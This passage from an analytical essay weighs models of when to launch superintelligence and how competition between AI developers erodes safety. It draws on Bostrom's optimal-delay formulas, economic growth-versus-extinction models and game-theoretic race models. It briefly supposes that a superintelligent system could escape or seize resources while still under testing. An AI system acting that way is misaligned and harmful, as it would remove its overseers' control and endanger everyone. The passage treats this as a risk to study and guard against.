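The limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. If it could add the full amount but only one person in ten received the treatment, the average would be 176 years and the limit 77%. The test also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude. Including them would lower the limit further.

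Never building superintelligence is also a weak alternative, because hardly anyone defends it. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an indefinite worldwide ban, seem to favour building it eventually. Similarly, a patient facing an operation with a 97% death rate would ask whether surgeons were likely to get better at it before deciding whether to have it now.

### Waiting for a better surgeon

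Bostrom therefore lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Let $p$ be the chance that a launch kills everyone, and let $r$ be the rate at which research lowers it. People die at a rate $m_0$ of 2.5% a year before the launch and $m_1$ of 0.07% a year after a successful one. It is worth waiting until

$$r\,p = m_0(1-p) - m_1.$$

The left side is the yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe. The right side is the chance that a person dies while waiting and so misses a launch that would have succeeded, minus a little for the year of ordinary life they live in the meantime. Solving for $p$ gives the risk at which to launch:

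$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

If today's risk, $p_0$, is higher than $p^*$, the best delay is $\frac{1}{r}\ln(p_0/p^*)$ years. Otherwise it is best to launch at once. The table gives the delays in years that follow from Bostrom's formula. Its columns differ in how much of the remaining risk safety research removes each year.

| Risk if launched today | 1% removed | 5% removed | 20% removed | 50% removed |
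|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 21.3 | 10.2 | 4.8 |
| **Risk at launch, after any wait** | **69%** | **32%** | **9.8%** | **3.4%** |

Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually modest, typically a single-digit number of years, because a long wait is unnecessary when research is very fast and often pointless when it is very slow. But the risk that remains after the best delay is often high. When research removes 5% of the risk each year, the best moment to launch is when there is still a 32% chance of killing everyone.

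Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. An immediate launch gives the average person 700 more years in expectation, and waiting 8.8 years raises this to 774. Waiting 30 years cuts the risk to 11% but lowers the expectation to 611 years, because more than half of the people now alive would die before the launch. Bostrom favors haste because of those deaths.

He then makes the model more realistic in three ways. He discounts the future by 3% a year, so a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one today. He supposes that life after superintelligence is twice as good. And, drawing on surveys in health economics, he values each extra year of life somewhat less than the one before, so doubling a lifespan makes it about 67% more valuable instead of 100%. The next table adds these assumptions one at a time. The risk still starts at 50% and falls by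 5% a year.

| Assumptions | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Also discount by 3% a year | 44% | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Also make later life twice as good | 72% | 5.7 years | 37% |
| Also let extra years lose value | 61% | 9.1 years | 31% |

The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumptions, since an ordinary discount rate alone cuts it to 44%. The best delay changes less, staying between about 6 and 15 years. With the 3% discount rate, waiting is still worthwhile at any risk above about 52%, however good life after superintelligence would be, because the delay improves a person's chance of reaching it.

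The best date also differs from person to person. In the simplest version of the model, someone who expects to live ten more years would launch immediately at a risk of 50%, while someone who expects to live sixty more would wait about 15 years. Bostrom observes that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favor an earlier launch.

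He considers the reply that a person who reaches seventy has already had a full life, which would make long delays more attractive. He rejects it, partly because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds were willing to give up at most one month of their next year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show much about the value of living for centuries.

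### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may not advance at a steady rate. Before superintelligence is technically possible, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have a superintelligent system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very fast progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for perhaps a year, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

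This is why he recommends moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or going "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the risk is 50% when the system first exists, and a year of work on it cuts that by three-quarters, to 12.5%. If further research would remove only 5% of the remaining risk a year, the first table implies that waiting is worthwhile only when the risk is above 32%. The risk is already below that after one year, so the best pause lasts one year. In Bostrom's own scenarios, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. In some, it is better to reach the capability sooner than planned, because the productive period of safety work then starts earlier.

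Bostrom also replaces the fixed launch date with a series of safety tests. Researchers run a test whenever their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails it 20% of the time. Such tests can reveal a very high risk but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still help, because developers can launch early after repeated passes and wait after repeated failures. Unless the system starts out very dangerous, the best policy usually leads to a launch within a year or two.

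The recommendation to hurry towards the capability depends on the burst of progress, which nobody has observed with a superintelligent system. It also assumes that a finished system is fairly safe until people deploy it. If the system could escape or seize resources while researchers were still testing it, much of the danger would come before the planned pause. Bostrom allows for the world becoming more dangerous around that time, but in his model this is a reason to shorten the pause.

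The developer must also be able to pause after hurrying, or it takes the risk of speed without getting the benefit of the pause. Bostrom says the leading company is only a few months ahead at present, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire.

### How much is extra wealth worth?

Economists have asked a similar question about income. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) considers an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone, and a planner who decides how much to use it. Markus Academy (2023), in notes on a talk by Jones, describes this as choosing "years of use".

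If consumption $C$ grows at rate $g$ while the AI runs, and the yearly risk of extinction is $\delta$, the planner should stop when

$$\frac{u(C)}{C\,u'(C)} = \frac{g}{\delta},$$

where $u(C)$ is the wellbeing that consumption provides. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, at a speed that depends on $\gamma$, which again measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

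Suppose a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption today, and AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. If $\gamma$ is 1, that happens after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%. If $\gamma$ is 2, it happens after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the accumulated risk is about 4%.

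Growiec and Prettner compare a world without transformative AI, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one where AI takes over economic decisions and consumption grows much faster. They find the highest chance of immediate extinction that a planner would accept for the faster growth. The table uses their case with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

| $\gamma$ | Years of AI use in the worked case of Jones's model | Chance of extinction by then | Highest immediate risk in Growiec and Prettner |
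|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Forever | 100% | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 8% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 0.001% |

(The text of Growiec and Prettner's paper gives 0.0028% for the third case, but the table there has 0.0028 as a proportion, which is 0.28%.)

The answers vary so much because they depend on whether $\gamma$ is above 1. If it is, consumption can improve life only up to a ceiling, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. When $\gamma$ is 1 or lower, there is no ceiling, so a large enough increase in consumption can compensate for almost any risk. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

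The smallest published figures are much less reliable than the direction of the effect. Reproducing the results requires assuming that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, that would put subsistence at one dollar a year. Under that assumption, with $\gamma$ at 2, people already have 99.998% of the wellbeing that consumption could ever give them. If they instead consumed 50 times subsistence, the highest acceptable risk would be about 1.1% with $\gamma$ at 2 and about 9% with $\gamma$ at 1.5. Those risks are still low, but roughly 30 to 1,000 times higher than the published ones.

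A person near the ceiling gains little from a higher income but could gain a great deal from another century of life at the same income. According to Bostrom, Jones found that the acceptable risk rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality. Bostrom's results differ from Growiec and Prettner's mostly because they study AI's possible effect on consumption and leave out longer lives, while his results depend mainly on the number of extra years.

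In Jones's basic model, waiting also does not make AI safer, because the yearly risk stays constant. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model so that a pause can make AI safer. The original results contained a coding error, and correcting it made a pause the better choice for some settings where it had not been before.

Growiec and Prettner also consider a case in which extinction is certain but comes later. With $\gamma$ at 1 and the same growth and discount rates, their planner would accept human extinction if it came at least 42 years after the AI took over. With $\gamma$ at 1.5, the minimum rises to 196 years. A planner who discounts the future at 3% a year gives very little weight to the people who would have lived after that.

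### What if future people count too?

Bostrom's formula can also show how much depends on leaving out future generations. For someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, the cost of delay is the chance that some other catastrophe destroys it first. The 2.5% yearly death rate of individuals no longer matters. If we replace it with an existential risk of 0.1% a year and ignore any risk after a successful launch, the launch should take place when

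$$p = \frac{0.001}{0.001+r}.$$

With safety research removing 5% of the remaining risk each year, that is about 1.9%. Starting from 50%, the best delay is 64 years instead of 9. With the much lower background risk of 0.002% a year derived earlier from Ord's estimates, the best delay is about 140 years. Bostrom's earlier "Astronomical Waste" (2003) supports this kind of patience, arguing that reducing existential risk by one percentage point could be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

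Most people probably hold neither view in its pure form. Suppose those now alive were willing to give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for everyone who might come later. In the simplest model, the best delay would rise from about 9 years to 22, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall by half, from 32% to 16%. A small sacrifice can reduce the risk this much because waiting a little longer than is best for those now alive shortens their expected lifespan very little.

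One of the mathematician Olle Häggström's main complaints in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom excludes future people. Häggström writes that this restriction works as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom argue for speed and then say he was only exploring one perspective. Bostrom has told other critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it deserves some weight in a mixed view, and that its implications are useful to know. He also points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future.

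That is a good defense of the exercise, but it gives little support to the conclusion. Caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there will be any. Governments plan to keep nuclear waste buried for centuries, although almost everyone this protects has yet to be born. Bostrom's paper also states without qualification that surgery is the right analogy, but it is right only for someone who takes the person-affecting view.

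Bostrom acknowledges that old people may want a delay for the sake of their grandchildren. He replies that young people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents, so the two concerns roughly cancel out. This reply works only for relatives who are already alive. Someone who hopes to have grandchildren one day has a reason for caution, and no corresponding reason to hurry offsets it.

He also gives too little attention to other ways of saving lives. He grants that it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence if people expected ageing to slow by 90% within five years without it. But he treats such a breakthrough as a variation on his main model and never estimates how likely it is, even though that likelihood is one of the most important facts in deciding whether to wait.

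### Would the same arithmetic justify killing people?

In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk of catastrophe can be read as the fraction of people who die when superintelligence is launched. One reader objected that the 97% test would then permit killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% very long lives. Almost everyone would find this monstrous, even though average life expectancy is the same as in a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone.

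The objection is stronger if future generations matter at all. The surviving 3%, about 250 million people, could have children and rebuild, whereas a failed gamble would leave nobody. Anyone who gives even a little weight to those generations should therefore think the gamble worse than the massacre.

Bostrom replied that his test shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models take more into account. He also suggested that killing people may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even when the numbers are the same. The massacre would also have a very unequal outcome, which some people consider bad in itself.

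His first reply is correct, but the objection also applies to the later models, with a smaller percentage. Even with diminishing value and all his other adjustments, the best launch in the worked case carries a 31% risk of killing everyone, which is equivalent in expected deaths to killing about 2.5 billion people. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is also doubtful here, because a company that launches such a system is acting, and so is a government that approves it.

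Imposing a risk on people still differs somewhat from killing them on purpose. Societies let people drive cars knowing that some pedestrians will die, even though they would never choose the victims in advance. But each driver imposes only a tiny risk on each pedestrian, so the comparison does not support imposing risks of tens of percentage points.

### May anyone gamble on behalf of everyone?

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but a handful of company executives and politicians would decide for eight billion people whether to build superintelligence. Those who refused would face the same danger as those who agreed. Häggström complains that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent". Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a permanent ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

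He doubts that they would give it. He thinks that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would reject the question as mad and not name even 1%. He cites no survey, and a first reaction to such a strange offer may be a poor guide to what people want. But Bostrom's evidence has a similar weakness, because he takes it from choices about ordinary lifespans and applies it to lives of many centuries.

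A ban is also imposed on people who never agreed to it, as someone dying of cancer could point out, and this is the best reply to anyone who treats delay as harmless. But imposing the risk is harder to justify, since most moral and legal traditions require much stronger reasons for exposing a person to deadly danger than for failing to provide a cure that doesn't yet exist. A majority vote would only partly solve the problem of consent, because children could not vote and people who voted against the risk would still have to take it if they lost.

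Growiec and Prettner also warn that political leaders and the heads of AI companies could take far more risk than the typical person would want, because they may be unusually tolerant of risk or feel that competition leaves them no choice. They argue that people may reasonably fear a risk of human extinction more than an equal risk of their own death, because after one person dies, others can still have children. For example, a patient can accept a dangerous operation knowing that their family will survive if it fails.

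### Does progress also bring the end closer?

Some people favour faster progress for the sake of future generations too. They argue that if life keeps getting better, reaching every stage a year sooner makes the whole future better. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord (2024) shows that this depends on how humanity's history ends.

Let $v(t)$ be how good life is at time $t$, added up over everyone alive, and let humanity end at time $T$. The total value of the future is

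$$V = \int_0^T v(t)\,dt.$$

Now suppose the world jumps forward by one year, reaching every later stage a year early. If humanity still ends on the same date, it loses one year at today's standard of living and gains one at the highest standard it reaches. If life at that standard is 100 times as good as today, the net gain is worth 99 present years. But if the end also comes a year sooner, humanity goes through the same later stages at earlier dates and loses one year like the present.

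More generally, if the jump brings the end forward by $k$ years, the change in value is about

$$(1-k)\,v(T) - v(0).$$

An asteroid would strike on the same date however advanced the world was, so $k$ is 0 unless progress lets the world deflect it, which would postpone the end. If humanity is going to destroy itself with some future invention, reaching that invention a year sooner makes $k$ equal to 1. If hurrying also leaves the inventors less prepared, $k$ could be greater than 1, and the loss can be very large. With $k$ at 1.5 and the same 100-fold improvement, a one-year jump would lose as much value as 51 present years contain.

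Because the final years could be so good, the value of faster progress changes sign when $k$ is very close to 1. An advocate of speed needs only a modest chance that humanity's end is independent of progress, provided that faster progress never makes things worse. Ord thinks that people know too little about how progress affects extinction to assume this, and that this uncertainty undermines the usual case for advancing progress. He suggests either studying that connection or trying to change which kinds of progress come first.

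## Why would competitors go faster than is safe?

Competitors who agree on how much risk is worth taking can still end up taking more than any of them wants. A company or government controls only its own speed. If it slows down, it alone falls behind, but everyone, including its rivals, shares the gain in safety.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast (all numbers in this example are invented). If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins 90% of the time. The chance of a disaster is 5% if both are careful, 15% if only one is fast, and 20% if both are fast. After a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses $L$.

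The table gives a developer's expected payoff, which is the chance of avoiding disaster times the chance of winning times 100, minus the chance of disaster times $L$.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Be careful** | $47.5 - 0.05L$ | $8.5 - 0.15L$ |
| **Be fast** | $76.5 - 0.15L$ | $40 - 0.20L$ |

If a developer's rival is careful, going fast adds 29 to the developer's expected prize and $0.10L$ to its expected loss, where $L$ is what it would lose in a disaster. Going fast is therefore worthwhile if $L$ is below 290. If the rival is fast, going fast adds 31.5 to the expected prize and only $0.05L$ to the expected loss, so it is worthwhile if $L$ is below 630. The outcome therefore depends on how large $L$ is for each developer.

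| Cost of a disaster to each | What the developers do | What would make them careful |
|---|---|---|
| Below 290 | Both race | A binding rule |
| 290 to 630 | Both race or both are careful | Trust and verification |
| Above 630 | Both are careful | Nothing further |

When $L$ is below 290, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If $L$ is 200, for example, two careful developers can each expect 37.5 and two fast ones can each expect 0, yet each developer does better by going fast whatever the other does. Promising to be careful doesn't solve this, because each would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its word. With $L$ still at 200, a fine of more than 9 for going fast would make being careful the better choice if the rival is careful, and a fine of more than 21.5 would make it the better choice whatever the rival does.

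When $L$ is between 290 and 630, neither developer wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping, but neither wants to be the only careful one. At an $L$ of 400, a developer should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 51% likely to be careful too. That threshold is 94% when $L$ is 300 and 24% when $L$ is 500. Inspections can provide the necessary confidence without penalties.

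It is hard to tell from AI companies' statements which of these games they are playing. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) takes this to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would give the same answer, because it also prefers a joint pause to a race. To tell the games apart, we would need to know whether a developer would still hold back once the others had stopped.

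$L$ includes only the losses the developer cares about. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so a company that cares only about money probably belongs in the lowest range, although its executives might also value their own lives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many possible harms would fall on third parties, which weakens companies' incentives to prevent them.

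Beliefs about the danger matter just as much. If the developers thought each chance of disaster was a tenth as large, they would race until $L$ reached 3,890 instead of 290. One optimistic developer can be enough to start a race. With $L$ at 500, a developer who knows the true risks would prefer that both be careful, but it does better by going fast if it expects an optimistic rival to do so.

### How much safety will a team give up?

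Real developers can choose from more than two levels of safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each of $n$ teams chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Each team also has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability $s$, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

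A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets $1-e$, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e=0$ the team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the two-developer game, enmity would be $100/(100+L)$, so the thresholds of $L=290$ and $L=630$ correspond to about 0.26 and 0.14. A team can have high enmity without disliking its rival if it badly wants the prize and has little to lose from a disaster.

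The simplest case is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by $\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway, it now has a more dangerous AI. The gain and the cost balance when

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

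When the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Teams are less careful when there are more of them or more enmity between them. A higher $\mu$ makes them more careful, because differences in skill matter more and cutting corners is less likely to decide the race.

If each team knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{en-e+1},$$

again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams cut the most corners. If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap $\Delta$ between the best two matters. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to accept a safety level of just under $s-\Delta$. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. The leader can therefore be only as careful as

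$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

before the runner-up would rather cut corners and overtake it.

The next table gives the chance of disaster that follows from these formulas.

| Capability ranges up to | Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
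| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a lot. A disaster then requires a weak winner, which is less likely with five teams than with fewer, because all five would have to be weak.

Surprisingly, more knowledge tends to make the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know its own strength has no special reason to be reckless. Once teams learn their own strength, the weak ones know they need to take risks to win, but this is dangerous only if no stronger, more careful team beats them. Once teams also know each other's strength, there is danger whenever the two best teams are close, which happens more often than every team being weak. In the last row of the table, where skill matters little and enmity is moderate, the race is safer when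 teams know everyone's strength than when they know only their own, though it is still safest when they know neither.

I would not read this as a case for secrecy, which Armstrong and colleagues note can make it harder to build trust. The high figures in the table also come from high enmity, and few people would find a competitor's success half as bad as a catastrophe that killed them. For two teams with full knowledge and a capability range of 1, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.1 cuts the risk from 67% to about 10%.

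### What if luck decides the race?

In that model, the highest score always wins, so a tiny gap in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. Two states again trade safety for performance $k$, but state $i$ now beats state $j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}},$$

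where the $e$ in this formula is the mathematical constant and $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. With $m=1$, a lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning. With $m=10$, it gives more than 99%.

If two states know they are equally capable, each one's best choice of safety level is $s = 2/(m\eta)$, up to a maximum of 1, where $\eta$ is their enmity. At full enmity, both choose complete safety if $m$ is 2 or less, but the chance of disaster rises to 50% if $m$ is 4 and to 80% if it is 10. So a race between equals, even bitter enemies, is dangerous only when a small lead is likely to settle it.

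The earlier warning about information also depends on how decisive the race is. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart or cut corners if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive.

Rivals who are far apart do not always become more cautious, though. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or sometimes deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning, but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

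A state that is behind holds back from deploying a dangerous version of the technology if enmity is moderate or if it has little chance of winning anyway. Closing the gap then raises the risk, because it gives that state a reason to deploy. If enmity is high and the state is only somewhat behind, it deploys a dangerous version because it could not win otherwise, so closing the gap lowers the risk. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace, where a runner who is slightly behind has more reason to cheat than one who is level or one who has no hope. A policy of keeping a rival behind could make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on how far behind the rival is and how badly it wants to win.

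Their paper also shows how safety improvements can backfire. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17%. Above about 20%, both can refrain. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because states would start using a version they had previously avoided. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements always help.

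### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

Competitors have two separate reasons to go too fast. They want to win the prize, and they do not bear all of the risk that their speed creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate them. He extends his earlier scenario of the run-up to AI that outperforms top human experts from one laboratory to several, and asks how much a month of delay must reduce cumulative risk before a laboratory will accept it. With $N$ competing laboratories, the answer is

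$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Gan sets the monthly discount rate, $r$, at 0.25%; $\kappa$, which is how strongly an earlier arrival improves a laboratory's odds of winning, at 0.075; and $\pi$, the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain, at 0.5. If a common rule set the pace for everyone, a month of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced cumulative risk by at least 0.25 percentage points. When three laboratories each set their own pace, that threshold rises to 0.75 points even without a prize, because each counts only a third of the danger it adds. Competition for the prize adds another 7.5 points, which brings the threshold to about 8.3.

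| Scenario | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four laboratories racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing, with arrival date half as important | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three choosing separately, with speed irrelevant to the prize | 55 | 12% |
| Three under a common rule | 69 | 6% |

The prize seems responsible for nearly all the danger partly because of how Gan built the model. He chose $\kappa$ so that three laboratories would race at the speed he had already assumed. His result therefore estimates how strong the desire to win would have to be to explain such a race, but it isn't evidence that the desire is that strong. The prize's share of the risk also depends on the order in which he makes changes. If he removes the prize competition first, 91% of the avoidable risk disappears. If he first makes each laboratory count all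 the danger it adds, the prize competition accounts for only 39%. The two motives multiply each other, so weakening either one helps a great deal.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting an industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can.) Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The two-developer game can work the same way. If $L$ is 400 and both are fast, each expects to lose 40, but a developer that slowed down alone would expect to lose 51.5.

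A common proposal is to limit the computing power that firms can use. The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues only partly supports this. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because a firm with plenty of computing power can spare some of it for safety.

### Can rivals hold back on their own?

In the models so far, each competitor either chooses its speed only once or ignores what rivals have done. Real companies can watch their rivals and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety.

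They find the same three cases as in the two-developer game. The firms race when the risk is low, keep pace with safety when it is high, and may do either in between. If the danger to their own profits is great enough, the firms hold back even without a regulator.

But the danger may have to be large before firms hold back. Suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they went at full speed, and that safety advances half as fast. Holding back would then lower their profit growth by ten percentage points a year. In the model, holding back makes both firms better off only if racing is about as bad for them as a constant 10% yearly risk of disaster. That is a hundred times the 0.1% present risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assumed. Firms that cared about losses to other people would hold back at a lower level of risk.

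Holding back is also harder if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that can build more capable systems internally before its rival notices has more to gain from secretly speeding up. This is consistent with the finding that ignorance is safest, since the two results concern different kinds of knowledge. Learning that a rival is almost as capable may tempt a developer to cut corners, but being able to see that the rival has slowed down makes it less risky to do the same.

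*Racing to Ruin* adds that transparency is not enough without trust. Even when both firms would prefer to stop together, they race until disaster strikes if each suspects strongly enough that the other might never stop. At moderate levels of trust, quicker detection can backfire because it lets each firm wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. With still quicker detection, stopping becomes attractive again.

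*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave in such situations. Participants played a race lasting at least five rounds. Safe development moved a player forward one step per round and unsafe development one and a half, but each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback. Participants responded to their opponent, tended to stick with their early choices, and were driven by a fear of falling behind. A taste for risk alone did not explain who chose unsafe development.

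That fits the idea that many people would be careful if they expected others to be careful too. But it is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives language models a similar game in which the loser never faces a setback.

### Do markets reward safety?

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms deploy AI too early or too late. Firms may deploy too early when there is an advantage to being first, but they may also wait too long because they want to let their rivals experiment first and learn from the results. Waiting too long is more likely when coming second is nearly as good as coming first.

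Companies may also earn more by being safe. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that AI developers' interests are often less opposed than people think. They list five conditions that make cooperation on safety easier, and each has a counterpart in the two-developer game:

| Condition | In the two-developer game |
|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer expects the other to be careful |
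| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both are careful |
| Low exposure | A careful developer loses little if its rival is fast |
| Low advantage | A fast developer gains little over a careful one |
| Shared downside | Both lose a lot if both are fast |

Customers, courts and recruits can weaken the incentive to rush. If careless companies lose customers and have to pay for the harm they cause, they gain less from speed. Caution is also less of a disadvantage if skilled researchers prefer to work for careful companies.

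Drug companies gain a great deal by being first to market, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that they rarely compete by cutting safety. Regulators reject inadequately tested drugs, injured patients can sue, and doctors prefer medicines with a good record. Most AI products face no comparable approval process, and customers find it hard to judge their safety. The Civitas Institute, which favors relying more on competition, argues that customers are becoming better informed as researchers and companies publish more about how models behave. But CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that companies' business strategies may raise or lower customers' demand for safety.

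I think the comparison with medicine is too optimistic for catastrophic risks. Patients suffer the harm from an unsafe drug themselves, so they have a strong reason to prefer a safe one. A business that uses AI to write software bears almost none of the risk that a later model will help someone engineer a pathogen. Customers will pay for an AI that doesn't leak their data or delete their files, but they have little reason to pay for protecting everyone else.

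Liability is supposed to fill that gap, and it works reasonably well for harms a company can afford to pay for. But a company that could cause damage worth a hundred times its value has no more to lose in court than one that could cause damage equal to its value. After an existential catastrophe, there would be nobody to sue. Liability could still prevent some catastrophes by making companies more careful about smaller accidents with the same causes.

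### A race to the top

Amodei believes that a company can use market forces to make its rivals safer. He co-founded Anthropic partly on this theory, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company develops responsible practices, publishes its safety research and shows that it can still succeed, and others then copy it. He distinguishes this from building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

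His main example is recruitment. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of what recruits want.

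Amodei concedes that a company sets an example most effectively when it is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better practices, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff if the best practices are still far from adequate, as he believes they are. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company doesn't need to be in the lead to set an example.

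The race models give a rough idea of what the strategy has to achieve. In Gan's scenario, adding a third laboratory raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. If all three then learned from safety research 25% faster, perhaps because the newcomer shared its methods, the risk would fall only to 66%. It would fall to 63% if the laboratories didn't respond to the lower danger by racing harder. On these numbers, the newcomer would do more harm by joining the race than good by sharing its research. But the scenario assumes that the third laboratory is just like the other two. If it replaced a more careless competitor, or persuaded the others to accept a common speed limit, it could easily do more good than harm.

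A race to the top also probably works better for some practices than for others. A company can publish a risk report or let outsiders test a model with little sacrifice, and recruits can easily notice that it did. But a company that waits six months to release a model may lose much of its lead, and many of the same recruits want to work on the most advanced systems. So a company that attracts recruits through the easier practices may still lose them if it delays its models.

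### Does the winner take everything?

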